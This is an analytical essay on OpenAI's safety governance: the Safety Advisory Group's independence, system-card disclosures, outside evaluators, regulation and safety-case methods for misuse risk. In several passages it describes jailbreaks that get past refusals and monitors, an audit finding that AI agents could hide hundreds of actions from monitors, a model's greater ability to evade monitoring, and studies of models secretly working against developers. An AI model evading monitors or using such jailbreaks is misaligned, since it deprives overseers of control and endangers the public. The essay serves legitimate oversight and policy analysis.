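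Assessing how large a risk is takes technical knowledge, and accepting it as worth taking takes authority, so it makes sense to give the two jobs to different people. But the SAG can't find safeguards sufficient without also judging how much risk is acceptable, as shown by the two imaginary reviewers who agreed on the risk but not on the limit. The chief executive can then replace the SAG's judgment with a different one.

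OpenAI doesn't specify in the framework which staff compile the Safeguards Report, and it doesn't require them to be independent of the people who built the safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* suggests that the source of the report's evidence may have changed in 2026, though OpenAI disputes the account.

### How independent is the SAG?

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants diverse perspectives and a mix of experienced and new members. But a chief executive who found a member too cautious could let that person's term run out instead of dismissing them.

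OpenAI also states that the SAG can't "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a decision by delaying its own. Leadership can decide without the SAG taking part at all and, as written, this power covers decisions to release a model. There is a good argument for letting leadership act alone in an emergency, since nobody should have to wait for a committee before switching off a released model that turns out to be helping people build weapons. But OpenAI has a separate fast track for urgent cases, and it could have limited the power to decisions that make a model safer.

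The instruction to keep recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive" also affects what the SAG is likely to ask for. Under it, the SAG shouldn't demand a two-month delay if a new filter would fix the problem in a week. The instruction is less helpful when nobody knows whether the filter will work, because it favors members who want to try the filter over those who want to wait.

The SAG decides some questions itself, such as whether to approve a threat model and, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model. It also settles staff disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

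The SAG's role in the newer reviews between stages is less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its judgments about the combined protections "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG is responsible for assessing the safeguards of every covered deployment. OpenAI may have meant only that the SAG needn't examine every smaller decision, but the wording could also mean that the SAG's role has been reduced.

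### If the SAG and the chief executive disagree

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI wants to offer the public a model with High capability in biology. Testers have found a jailbreak that gets past both the refusals and the monitor, and staff expect a fix to take six weeks. The SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends limiting access to vetted laboratories until the jailbreak is fixed. The chief executive wants to release the model to everyone now.

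The SAG sends the chief executive its recommendation, its reasons and the risks it sees. The chief executive can reject the recommendation, but OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards still applies. If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, the chief executive would have to conclude that it was wrong before releasing the model. Agreeing with the SAG and releasing the model anyway would break the rule, since the power to accept residual risk can't sensibly cover risks that the framework forbids. But nobody else has to confirm the chief executive's conclusion, so outsiders might not be able to tell an honest disagreement from a violation.

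The board can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. A September 2026 proposal would give several executives a veto as well. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board about overruling the SAG, or to wait for the board's review. The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", so it might find out in time. If it found out only after the release, the board could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not get back model weights that OpenAI had released.

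In 2024, Altman left the committee, and it became an independent board committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that the committee would be able to delay releases until they met safety criteria (*OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*). That power is more useful than reviewing or reversing a decision, because a delay prevents harm that a later reversal might not undo. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI mentions the committee's power to review decisions and the board's power to reverse them, but not the committee's power to delay a release.

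OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI described in 2023. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and the first model it reviewed was GPT-4. The SAG, by contrast, can only advise on a release.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the SAG receives and the SAG's decision and reasoning. It makes no specific commitment to record why leadership rejected the SAG's advice, which is the part of the record that the board would most need. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits on highly sensitive information. If they saw that leadership had overruled the SAG, they could also report a possible violation. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports, but it doesn't promise to hold the release while it does so.

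### Outside experts and stress tests

The SAG may ask outside specialists, who needn't be experts in AI, for an opinion on the evidence. A virologist could judge whether an answer that got past a filter would help someone make a weapon, but probably not how hard the jailbreak was to find. The SAG treats such an opinion as one part of the evidence.

OpenAI also provides for third-party stress tests, in which outsiders attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. This commitment is conditional, like its others on outside testing, though OpenAI says it may seek such tests particularly for models above the High threshold. OpenAI could therefore release a High model to the public without any outside test of its safeguards.

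For High models, OpenAI requires regular outside audits of its security controls, but not of its safeguards against misuse. It is hard to see why protection against someone stealing the model should need an outside audit when protection against someone using it to build a weapon doesn't.

Some outside testing also covers what a model can do, which is separate from whether its safeguards work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organizations evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing it.

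A 2026 review did test safeguards directly. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each had one researcher examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits hadn't verified the fixes.

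This is good evidence that outsiders can improve OpenAI's safeguards, but weaker evidence of accountability. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

METR (2026) had described a similar limit in June in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

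### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to match a pledge by Anthropic to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He said they would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, whose terms Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this.
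- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

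The assessors can get access to material that outsiders rarely see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

But the assessors have much less access than employees. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team talks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that conversations with employees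 help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This is a reasonable defense of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI has started to act on the pledge but hasn't yet fulfilled it.

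Some terms are better than in the summer review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

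The assessments could help the SAG judge whether OpenAI would catch a misaligned model. They will be less useful for judging safeguards against misuse, such as a filter that stops the public from getting help with biological weapons, because OpenAI chose to focus the first phase on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in a planned eight-week follow-up in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to tell it how test results affect release decisions. Leadership still makes the final decision on a release, whatever the assessors find.

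### Can OpenAI judge itself?

The case against leaving the judgment to OpenAI is that its leadership appoints the SAG, can ignore its advice, and runs the business that benefits from a release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

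OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and published reports. Bonta's allegations concern how OpenAI developed and tested models more than how the SAG reviews releases. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked a judge to order the company to change its practices. If he succeeds, someone OpenAI's leadership didn't appoint would help decide what counts as adequate protection.

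OpenAI can argue that its own reviewers know its systems far better than outsiders do. The investigation after the Hugging Face attack supports this. Mother Jones reported that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site. It also reported that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which had worse judgment than human researchers. Insiders have more time and can ask a colleague what a confusing log means. But OpenAI decides how much time and access outsiders get, so it is responsible for part of their disadvantage. Knowing the systems also helps a reviewer find a weakness more than it helps them insist on a costly delay.

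The other main reply is that the board can overrule the chief executive. This check depends on the board hearing about a dispute in time and being willing to act.

A case in which the SAG or the board changed a decision about safeguards would be useful evidence here. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be such a case, but the reason OpenAI gave in November, that it needed more time, doesn't show whether the SAG objected, the board intervened or the chief executive acted unprompted. OpenAI reported that the SAG agreed with the company's position on GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those reports don't show that the SAG approves everything, because staff may fix problems before asking for its approval, and OpenAI has little reason to announce that its advisers rejected a plan.

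OpenAI could make the SAG more independent without losing its members' expertise. The board could appoint the SAG's chair. Before a release, leadership could be required to send the board any SAG recommendation it wanted to reject. The board could set a deadline for its own answer so that nobody could use the review to stall the release.

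## How much of the reasoning is published?

People outside OpenAI take no part in the SAG's review or leadership's decision, so they have to judge both from what the company publishes. OpenAI says in the introduction to Version 2 that the framework explains how the company will "confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". But OpenAI promises less than that in its detailed disclosure commitments in section 5.2.

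### What OpenAI promises

For major deployments, OpenAI commits in section 5.2 to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability results, "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other facts about the model that were decisive. For models beyond a High threshold, it also commits to publishing information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize its results and the safeguard information "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other grounds.

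The Safeguards Report isn't on the list, and neither are the efficacy thresholds, the assessment of residual risk or the SAG's recommendation.

A company can describe its safeguards accurately without showing that they are sufficient. OpenAI would be giving information about its safeguards if it reported that a filter checks every answer, staff review suspicious accounts and some customers have to prove their identity. To show that these safeguards were sufficient, it would also have to publish how often each one fails, how often each can fail before the risk becomes too high, and why the remaining risk is small enough. The promise to publish its reasoning could cover all of this, but OpenAI sets no minimum level of detail.

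OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish anything before a release. It issued the cards for ChatGPT agent and Astra on the day each one launched, so outsiders couldn't check the reasoning in them until people were already using the model. With Astra, OpenAI gave more notice of the dangers than section 5.2 requires. It made its first announcement almost four weeks before the release, and in *Path to Astra* it published some safeguard results early and promised to be open about the remaining risks.

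### Four system cards

In both the ChatGPT agent card and the Astra card, OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The table compares these two cards, and the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with the four things a Safeguards Report should contain. "Given" means the card has specific findings a reader can examine, and "summarized" means it has only a general account.

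| What a Safeguards Report should contain | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm, matched with safeguards | Summarized | Summarized | Summarized for misuse; absent for a misaligned model | Summarized |
| Efficacy of the safeguards | Given | Given, but the monitor results are from July | Given, but some results are from earlier models | Given |
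| Residual risk | Summarized | Summarized | Summarized | Summarized for a misaligned model; absent for misuse |
| Limitations | Given | Summarized | Given | Given |

OpenAI does not fully match safeguards to the routes to harm in any of the cards. In the ChatGPT agent card, it named two routes in biology, which were helping novices with known threats and helping experts with them. It also listed weaknesses an attacker might exploit, for example by using several accounts or taking over someone else's. The card then describes the safeguards, but readers have to work out which weakness each one addresses. The measures to stop banned users from returning clearly apply to people with several accounts, but it is much less clear what would stop an attacker who had taken over a trustworthy user's account.

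For Astra, OpenAI gave more detail about the harm it wanted to prevent in cybersecurity. It named three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It described its safeguards for cybersecurity as a whole rather than for each scenario, so a reader can't tell whether the protection is equally strong in all three.

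The cards are most complete on efficacy, where all four include test results. The ChatGPT agent card also includes something close to an efficacy threshold. OpenAI set the biology classifier to catch at least 95% of relevant content, and it caught 96.0% in the test. OpenAI gave no such target for the reasoning monitor, so its recall of 83.8% could be well above what OpenAI required or a shortfall that the SAG accepted.

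The residual-risk row is the weakest. OpenAI assesses this risk only in words and doesn't estimate the probability of severe harm. For ChatGPT agent, it at least gave an argument, beginning with the claim that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. Critics can test such a claim, as the ten-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex later showed.

The safeguards section of the Astra card covers threats, training, monitoring, red-teaming, enforcement, access and security, but it contains no comparable argument about misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, but it didn't explain why the remaining risk was acceptable for a model that had reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient because of the work it had done to strengthen and test them, a reason it could give for almost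 any release.

The Astra card is also less clear about what the SAG concluded. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that the internal report informed the SAG's "finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". For Astra, it wrote that the report informed the SAG's "recommendation" and leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient". The SAG may well have recommended the release, but the sentence would also be true if the SAG had asked for changes and leadership had gone ahead without them.

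### The most and least informative cards

The Astra card is the most informative of the four, mainly because OpenAI specified where its protections stop. For example, its monitoring for misaligned behavior doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces developers use, because OpenAI says Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through another interface, the Responses API, have no lasting label linking them, so the monitor can't combine them into a full record or automatically pause the conversation.

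These details seem to qualify the card's opening overview, where OpenAI said it had added this monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in the public release. A developer who read only the overview might expect the monitor to stop a misbehaving agent, but it could only send an alert.

OpenAI also published unfavorable results about Astra, including its greater ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because the framework requires "information about safeguards" but doesn't specifically require unfavorable information. It keeps a dated list of changes to the card, so readers can see when it has corrected a figure or changed its interpretation.

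However, the Astra card is less informative than its predecessors about jailbreak testing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published how many hours testers had spent and how many universal jailbreaks they had found, so a reader could calculate the average time per jailbreak. For Astra, OpenAI reported that one part of its automated testing used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. It said the searches had found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, but it didn't say how many, so a reader can't tell how often the searches succeeded.

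OpenAI also wrote that four private testing organizations had found no jailbreaks that met its criteria for severity. It didn't name the organizations there, say how long they had worked, or publish the cutoffs it used. The result would be much weaker evidence if each organization had worked for two days than if each had worked for two months.

GPT-5's card is slightly less informative than the other three. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model as High capability in biology, as it had with ChatGPT agent. The red-teaming results were new and detailed, but OpenAI reused the monitor scores from ChatGPT agent's card and most of that card's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

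Readers can learn even less when OpenAI reuses a whole set of safeguards. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity. It said they had the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors and referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card. This may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had given the predecessors the same ratings. But to check the decision, a reader would have to work out whether that card's argument about the older models still applied to the new ones.

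### What security can and can't justify leaving out

OpenAI says it keeps the full report private because it includes details that could help attackers. This is plainly right for some of the material. While preparing for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI identified the "critical" steps in making a biological weapon. These are steps that an attacker can't skip, that many kinds of attackers have to take, and in which AI would be especially useful. Publishing the list would show attackers which steps to ask for help with. OpenAI published its definition of a critical step without naming the steps, and had outside experts check the work, which seems like the right compromise.

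The same reasoning applies to the text of a working jailbreak and to the number of suspicious requests OpenAI tolerates before it bans an account. If the limit were five, for example, someone who knew it could stop at four to avoid a ban.

Some reasons for withholding information are temporary. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into because some systems might not yet have fixes for the flaws. Once the fixes are in place, OpenAI could publish much more about how dangerous the model was. But it doesn't commit in section 5.2 to releasing redacted material later.

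Security is a poor reason to withhold an efficacy threshold. If OpenAI published that a monitor had to catch 95% of dangerous requests overall, an attacker would learn roughly what the odds were but not how to improve them. OpenAI published a minimum of this kind for its biology classifier in 2025, so it evidently didn't think that number was too dangerous to share. Publishing a breakdown by topic would be riskier, because it could reveal that the monitor was much worse at recognizing one kind of weapon than another.

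The case for secrecy is weaker still for the overall assessment of residual risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI put the yearly chance of severe harm from a model at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That range would not help an attacker, but it would let members of the public ask whether the risk was acceptable and how OpenAI had estimated it. OpenAI might reply that such an estimate is too uncertain to publish. That objection concerns the estimate's quality, and OpenAI could address it by publishing the uncertainty too.

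A critic raised a similar problem about security controls. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 post on the system card, the founder of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis wrote that OpenAI should say whether it claimed to have the High security controls its framework requires. In the card, OpenAI mentioned "additional security controls" against theft of an unrestricted version of the model, which doesn't answer the question, though a yes or no would give little help to anyone trying to steal the model.

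The critic added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" because the standard is so vague. This is a fair objection to a claim made without evidence, but the outside audits that OpenAI requires for its security controls could make the claim more credible, and the company says it will periodically publish summaries of their findings. An auditor's summary that covered a particular model would give readers some evidence without revealing the details of its protection.

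Companies also have a self-interested reason to leave things out, because critics can use what they publish against them. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex drew on OpenAI's statements in the card. If OpenAI had left out its explanation of why the misalignment safeguards didn't apply, the critics would have had much less evidence. A rule that let OpenAI omit its reasoning whenever it chose would therefore favor the company that disclosed the least.

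### What California and the EU require

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which supports the EU AI Act. California's term for the dangers in question is "catastrophic risk" and the EU's is "systemic risk", but OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both. It therefore often describes one process for the two sets of rules, with these differences:

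| | California's act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the public document** | It is the framework that the act calls for | It is a summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework |
| **Report on each model** | Transparency Report | Safety and Security Model Report |
| **When OpenAI updates the report** | No separate rule | When it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk |
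| **Company responsible** | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risk |
| **Yearly review of the framework** | Yes | Yes, with a plan to correct any failure to follow the code |

The rule about updating reports is a substantive addition. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI gives three examples of events that might undermine its basis for accepting the risk: further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident. Even if nothing obvious happens, OpenAI will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being similarly safe or safer.

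The exception for an upcoming release could leave readers without an explanation of whether the old model is still safe. That model may remain available for months after the new one is released, and the report on the new model won't necessarily cover it.

### A justification that can expire

Under the newer document, OpenAI may deploy a model if its residual risk falls within "acceptable levels", after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is higher, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This language follows the EU code, under which companies determine whether they can accept a systemic risk. The newer document presents the decision more openly than the 2025 framework does as a comparison between the remaining risk and a limit. But OpenAI doesn't publish the limit, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

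OpenAI's only example of a safety margin is its practice of treating a model as over a capability threshold when it can't rule that out. This margin applies to how dangerous the model might be, not to how well the safeguards work. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also adjusts its safeguard test results, for example by assuming that a monitor that caught 90% of attacks in testing would catch only 70% of the attacks that real criminals invent.

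The most useful addition is a documented justification, in which OpenAI says it will record why a model's risks are acceptable and include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Recommendations from the SAG, and from outside experts where available and appropriate, inform this justification.

Suppose OpenAI accepts the risk from a model partly because monitors can read its reasoning, and says this justification would no longer hold if the monitors missed more than 10% of harmful plans in tests. (The condition and the number are invented.) If the monitors missed 25% in a later test, OpenAI would have to reconsider its decision or explain why its own condition no longer mattered.

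OpenAI used an early version of this idea in the ChatGPT agent card, where it listed developments that might change its assumptions about biological threats. These included greater hostility between countries, unexpectedly capable public models, and changes in the number or regulation of contract laboratories. The list was too broad to show when the safeguards would stop being sufficient, but readers could at least see what to watch. In the safeguards section of the Astra card, published after the new framework, OpenAI didn't say what would invalidate its case.

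OpenAI promises to document the justification but doesn't say it will publish it. If the conditions stay private, outsiders who notice that one has been met won't know that it matters.

The Astra card also gives no probability of harm, although OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These estimates may be rough, since OpenAI says it uses risk tiers to estimate systemic risks where practicable. But if OpenAI had even a rough probability for Astra, the card could have included it.

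### A lower threshold for harm

The newer framework covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. OpenAI's 2025 threshold was thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, it is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

The lower threshold isn't stricter in every case:

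- **Injuries:** A chemical attack that gravely injured 3,000 people and killed 40 would be severe under the 2025 definition, which counts grave injuries as well as deaths. It would fall short of the newer figure for deaths.
- **Repeated attacks:** If criminals used a model for 500 separate cyberattacks that each cost $600 million, the total damage would be $300 billion. That is enough to meet the 2025 definition, but no single attack would reach $1 billion.

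OpenAI introduces the newer figures with the word "including", so it could still count cases like these.

The lower harm threshold may change less than it seems to, because OpenAI didn't lower its capability levels to match. The middle tier for biological and chemical risk repeats the 2025 definition of High almost word for word, and the top tier repeats the definition of Critical. A model in the bottom tier might give an expert "minor uplift", which could conceivably be enough to help with an attack that killed 60 people. OpenAI doesn't specify in the document which safeguards each tier requires, so it is unclear whether the lower threshold gives the public any extra protection from such a model.

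### What regulators may see

OpenAI doesn't list what it gives regulators but withholds from the public. Its description suggests that regulators get more, especially in Europe, where the public document only summarizes a longer framework. OpenAI says it records its risk assessments and safety measures in the Model Report and "also" publishes details in system cards, so the report may contain more than the cards. When an incident is serious enough that the law requires a report, OpenAI sends the authorities relevant information from its investigation.

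Regulators who can see more than the public could solve part of the secrecy problem. An official with the right expertise could read about a weakness in a biology monitor, check whether OpenAI had described it fairly in the system card, and keep the details secret. But OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether any regulator receives the Safeguards Report or the justification for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a list of the documents each regulator receives, without revealing anything about the safeguards to attackers.

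## How does a Safeguards Report compare with a safety case?

Safety cases serve a similar purpose to Safeguards Reports, and engineers in other dangerous industries have been writing them for decades. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York trace this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

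In the UK Ministry of Defence's widely used definition, from Defence Standard 00-56, a safety case is a structured argument and evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use. A Safeguards Report also presents evidence about a particular use, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly require a structured argument.

### How a safety case works

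In an invented example, a company has built a jet engine and wants to show that birds won't bring down the aircraft. It starts with a top claim that includes a criterion for acceptance, such as "bird strikes will cause a crash less than once in a billion flying hours". It then breaks this into smaller claims: the engine survives hitting one large bird, it survives a flock, and the pilots can land safely if the engine fails anyway. It supports each of these with evidence, such as a test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine.

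The company also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. A test with two-kilogram birds is convincing only if the aircraft will rarely meet heavier ones. Once the company writes down this assumption, a critic can ask about heavier birds such as geese, and the company has to answer, run another test or change the engine. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation so that they can spot unsupported claims.

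Someone outside the design team then assesses the case. In Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, for example, the regulator has to accept an installation's safety case before it can operate. The company also has to keep the case up to date from the first design until the system is retired. If an airline starts flying to an airport beside a goose reserve, then even with the same engine, the old argument about heavy birds no longer holds.

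British practice combines limits on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. As a general guide, the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death to any member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those limits, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

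OpenAI could have defined "sufficiently minimize" in a similar way. Suppose the risk from a model is already within the tolerable range, and another monitor would prevent deaths at an average cost of $2 million per death prevented. A British regulator would probably expect the company to add the monitor. The SAG might also recommend it, but could instead decide that the existing safeguards were sufficient.

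### A Safeguards Report rewritten as a safety case

The imaginary biology chatbot described earlier had three routes to harm: disguised questions, weapons projects split into parts, and banned users who return. The table presents a Safeguards Report on this chatbot as a safety case and compares each part with what OpenAI asks for in the 2025 framework.

| Part of the safety case | For the chatbot (invented) | In the 2025 framework |
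|---|---|---|
| Top claim, with a criterion | Releasing the chatbot adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of severe harm from a biological attack | A claim, but no numerical or comparative criterion |
| Setting | This model, with these users, tools and safeguards | Included |
| Claim that the list of routes is complete | Any other routes are too unlikely to matter | A list of routes, but no argument that it is complete |
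| Claim for each route | The filter stops disguised questions, the monitor catches split projects, and the identity check keeps out banned users | Included |
| Evidence | Red-team results for each safeguard | Included |
| Argument from the evidence to the claim | The testers were at least as skilled as likely attackers and attacked the system the public will use | Not required |
| Doubts, with answers | One trick might beat both the filter and the monitor, so testers attacked them together | Notable limitations, but no duty to answer them |
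| Independent assessment | A biologist and a security specialist from outside OpenAI check the case | Optional |
| Upkeep | OpenAI reopens the case if a new jailbreak spreads or the monitor changes | A review if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, and a new report if the old one no longer applies |

OpenAI could use a comparison as its criterion instead of a probability, claiming that the protected chatbot is no riskier than an unprotected model just below the High threshold. It releases models below that threshold without a Safeguards Report, so it evidently accepts their risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a similar comparison, in which safeguards reduce a dangerous model's risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

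The missing argument mattered when OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitor results for GPT-5. The reuse was sound only if the monitors worked as well on the new model's answers. A safety case would have required OpenAI to state this as a claim and then test or defend it, but the claim is easy to overlook in a report that simply lists safeguards and results.

OpenAI uses the term "Safeguards case" once in the framework, in its entry on models that can undermine their own safeguards. Elsewhere it writes "Safeguards Report". It doesn't explain the difference, which may just be imprecise wording. But a safety case would suit this problem well, because if a model can deceive its monitors, their test results become doubtful and the company needs to explain why anyone should still believe those results.

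### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues work through a full example for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to cause harm, so it has to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of risk. The attackers in the example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

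The developer begins by measuring how much time the safeguards cost an attacker:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent getting around the safeguards.
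4. It adds time for banned accounts. During the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them carry on. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then puts the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI adds. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of people who try to cause the harm in a year, and *D* is the damage from one success. The function *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying before they give up, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who tries for time *t* succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries.

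In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by slowing attackers down. If a novice could make *r* requests to the unprotected model in a time *r/Q*, and getting around the safeguards takes an extra *E(r)*, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Attackers can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes them longer, and many will give up first. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected model, subtracts the expected harm if nobody had the model, and compares the difference with its limit.

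Suppose 20 people a year try to make a weapon. Fifteen give up after 10 weeks and five after 30 weeks, and the safeguards triple the time everything takes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Unprotected model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.065 |
| Protected model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.005 |

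With the protected model, someone who works for 30 weeks gets only as far as they would have in 10 weeks without the safeguards, so their chance of success is 0.1%. The unprotected model adds 0.064 successful attacks a year, or one every 16 years on average. The protected model adds 0.004, or one every 250 years. The safeguards remove about 94% of the added risk, but a developer whose limit was 0.001 added attacks a year still couldn't release the model.

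OpenAI has published some of the figures that a calculation like this needs, such as how long testers took to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it concluded only that such jailbreaks were hard to find. The uplift model would compare the time it takes to find one with the length of the attack. If an attacker planned to work for 30 weeks, a jailbreak that took ten hours to find would hardly slow them down. The safeguards would then depend mostly on bans and quick patches. A novice would probably need far longer than the expert testers who found one in ten hours, and the developer would have to estimate how much longer.

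In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer also keeps testing the safeguards after release and lets its red team search the internet for new jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this deadline arbitrary but show how to check whether it is short enough. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless, but the risk still took three months to pass the limit because making a weapon is slow.

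### What the estimate depends on

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that attempts are independent, that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the AI affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. They also assume a fixed number of attempts each year, so the estimate could be too low if an easily available AI model encouraged more people to try.

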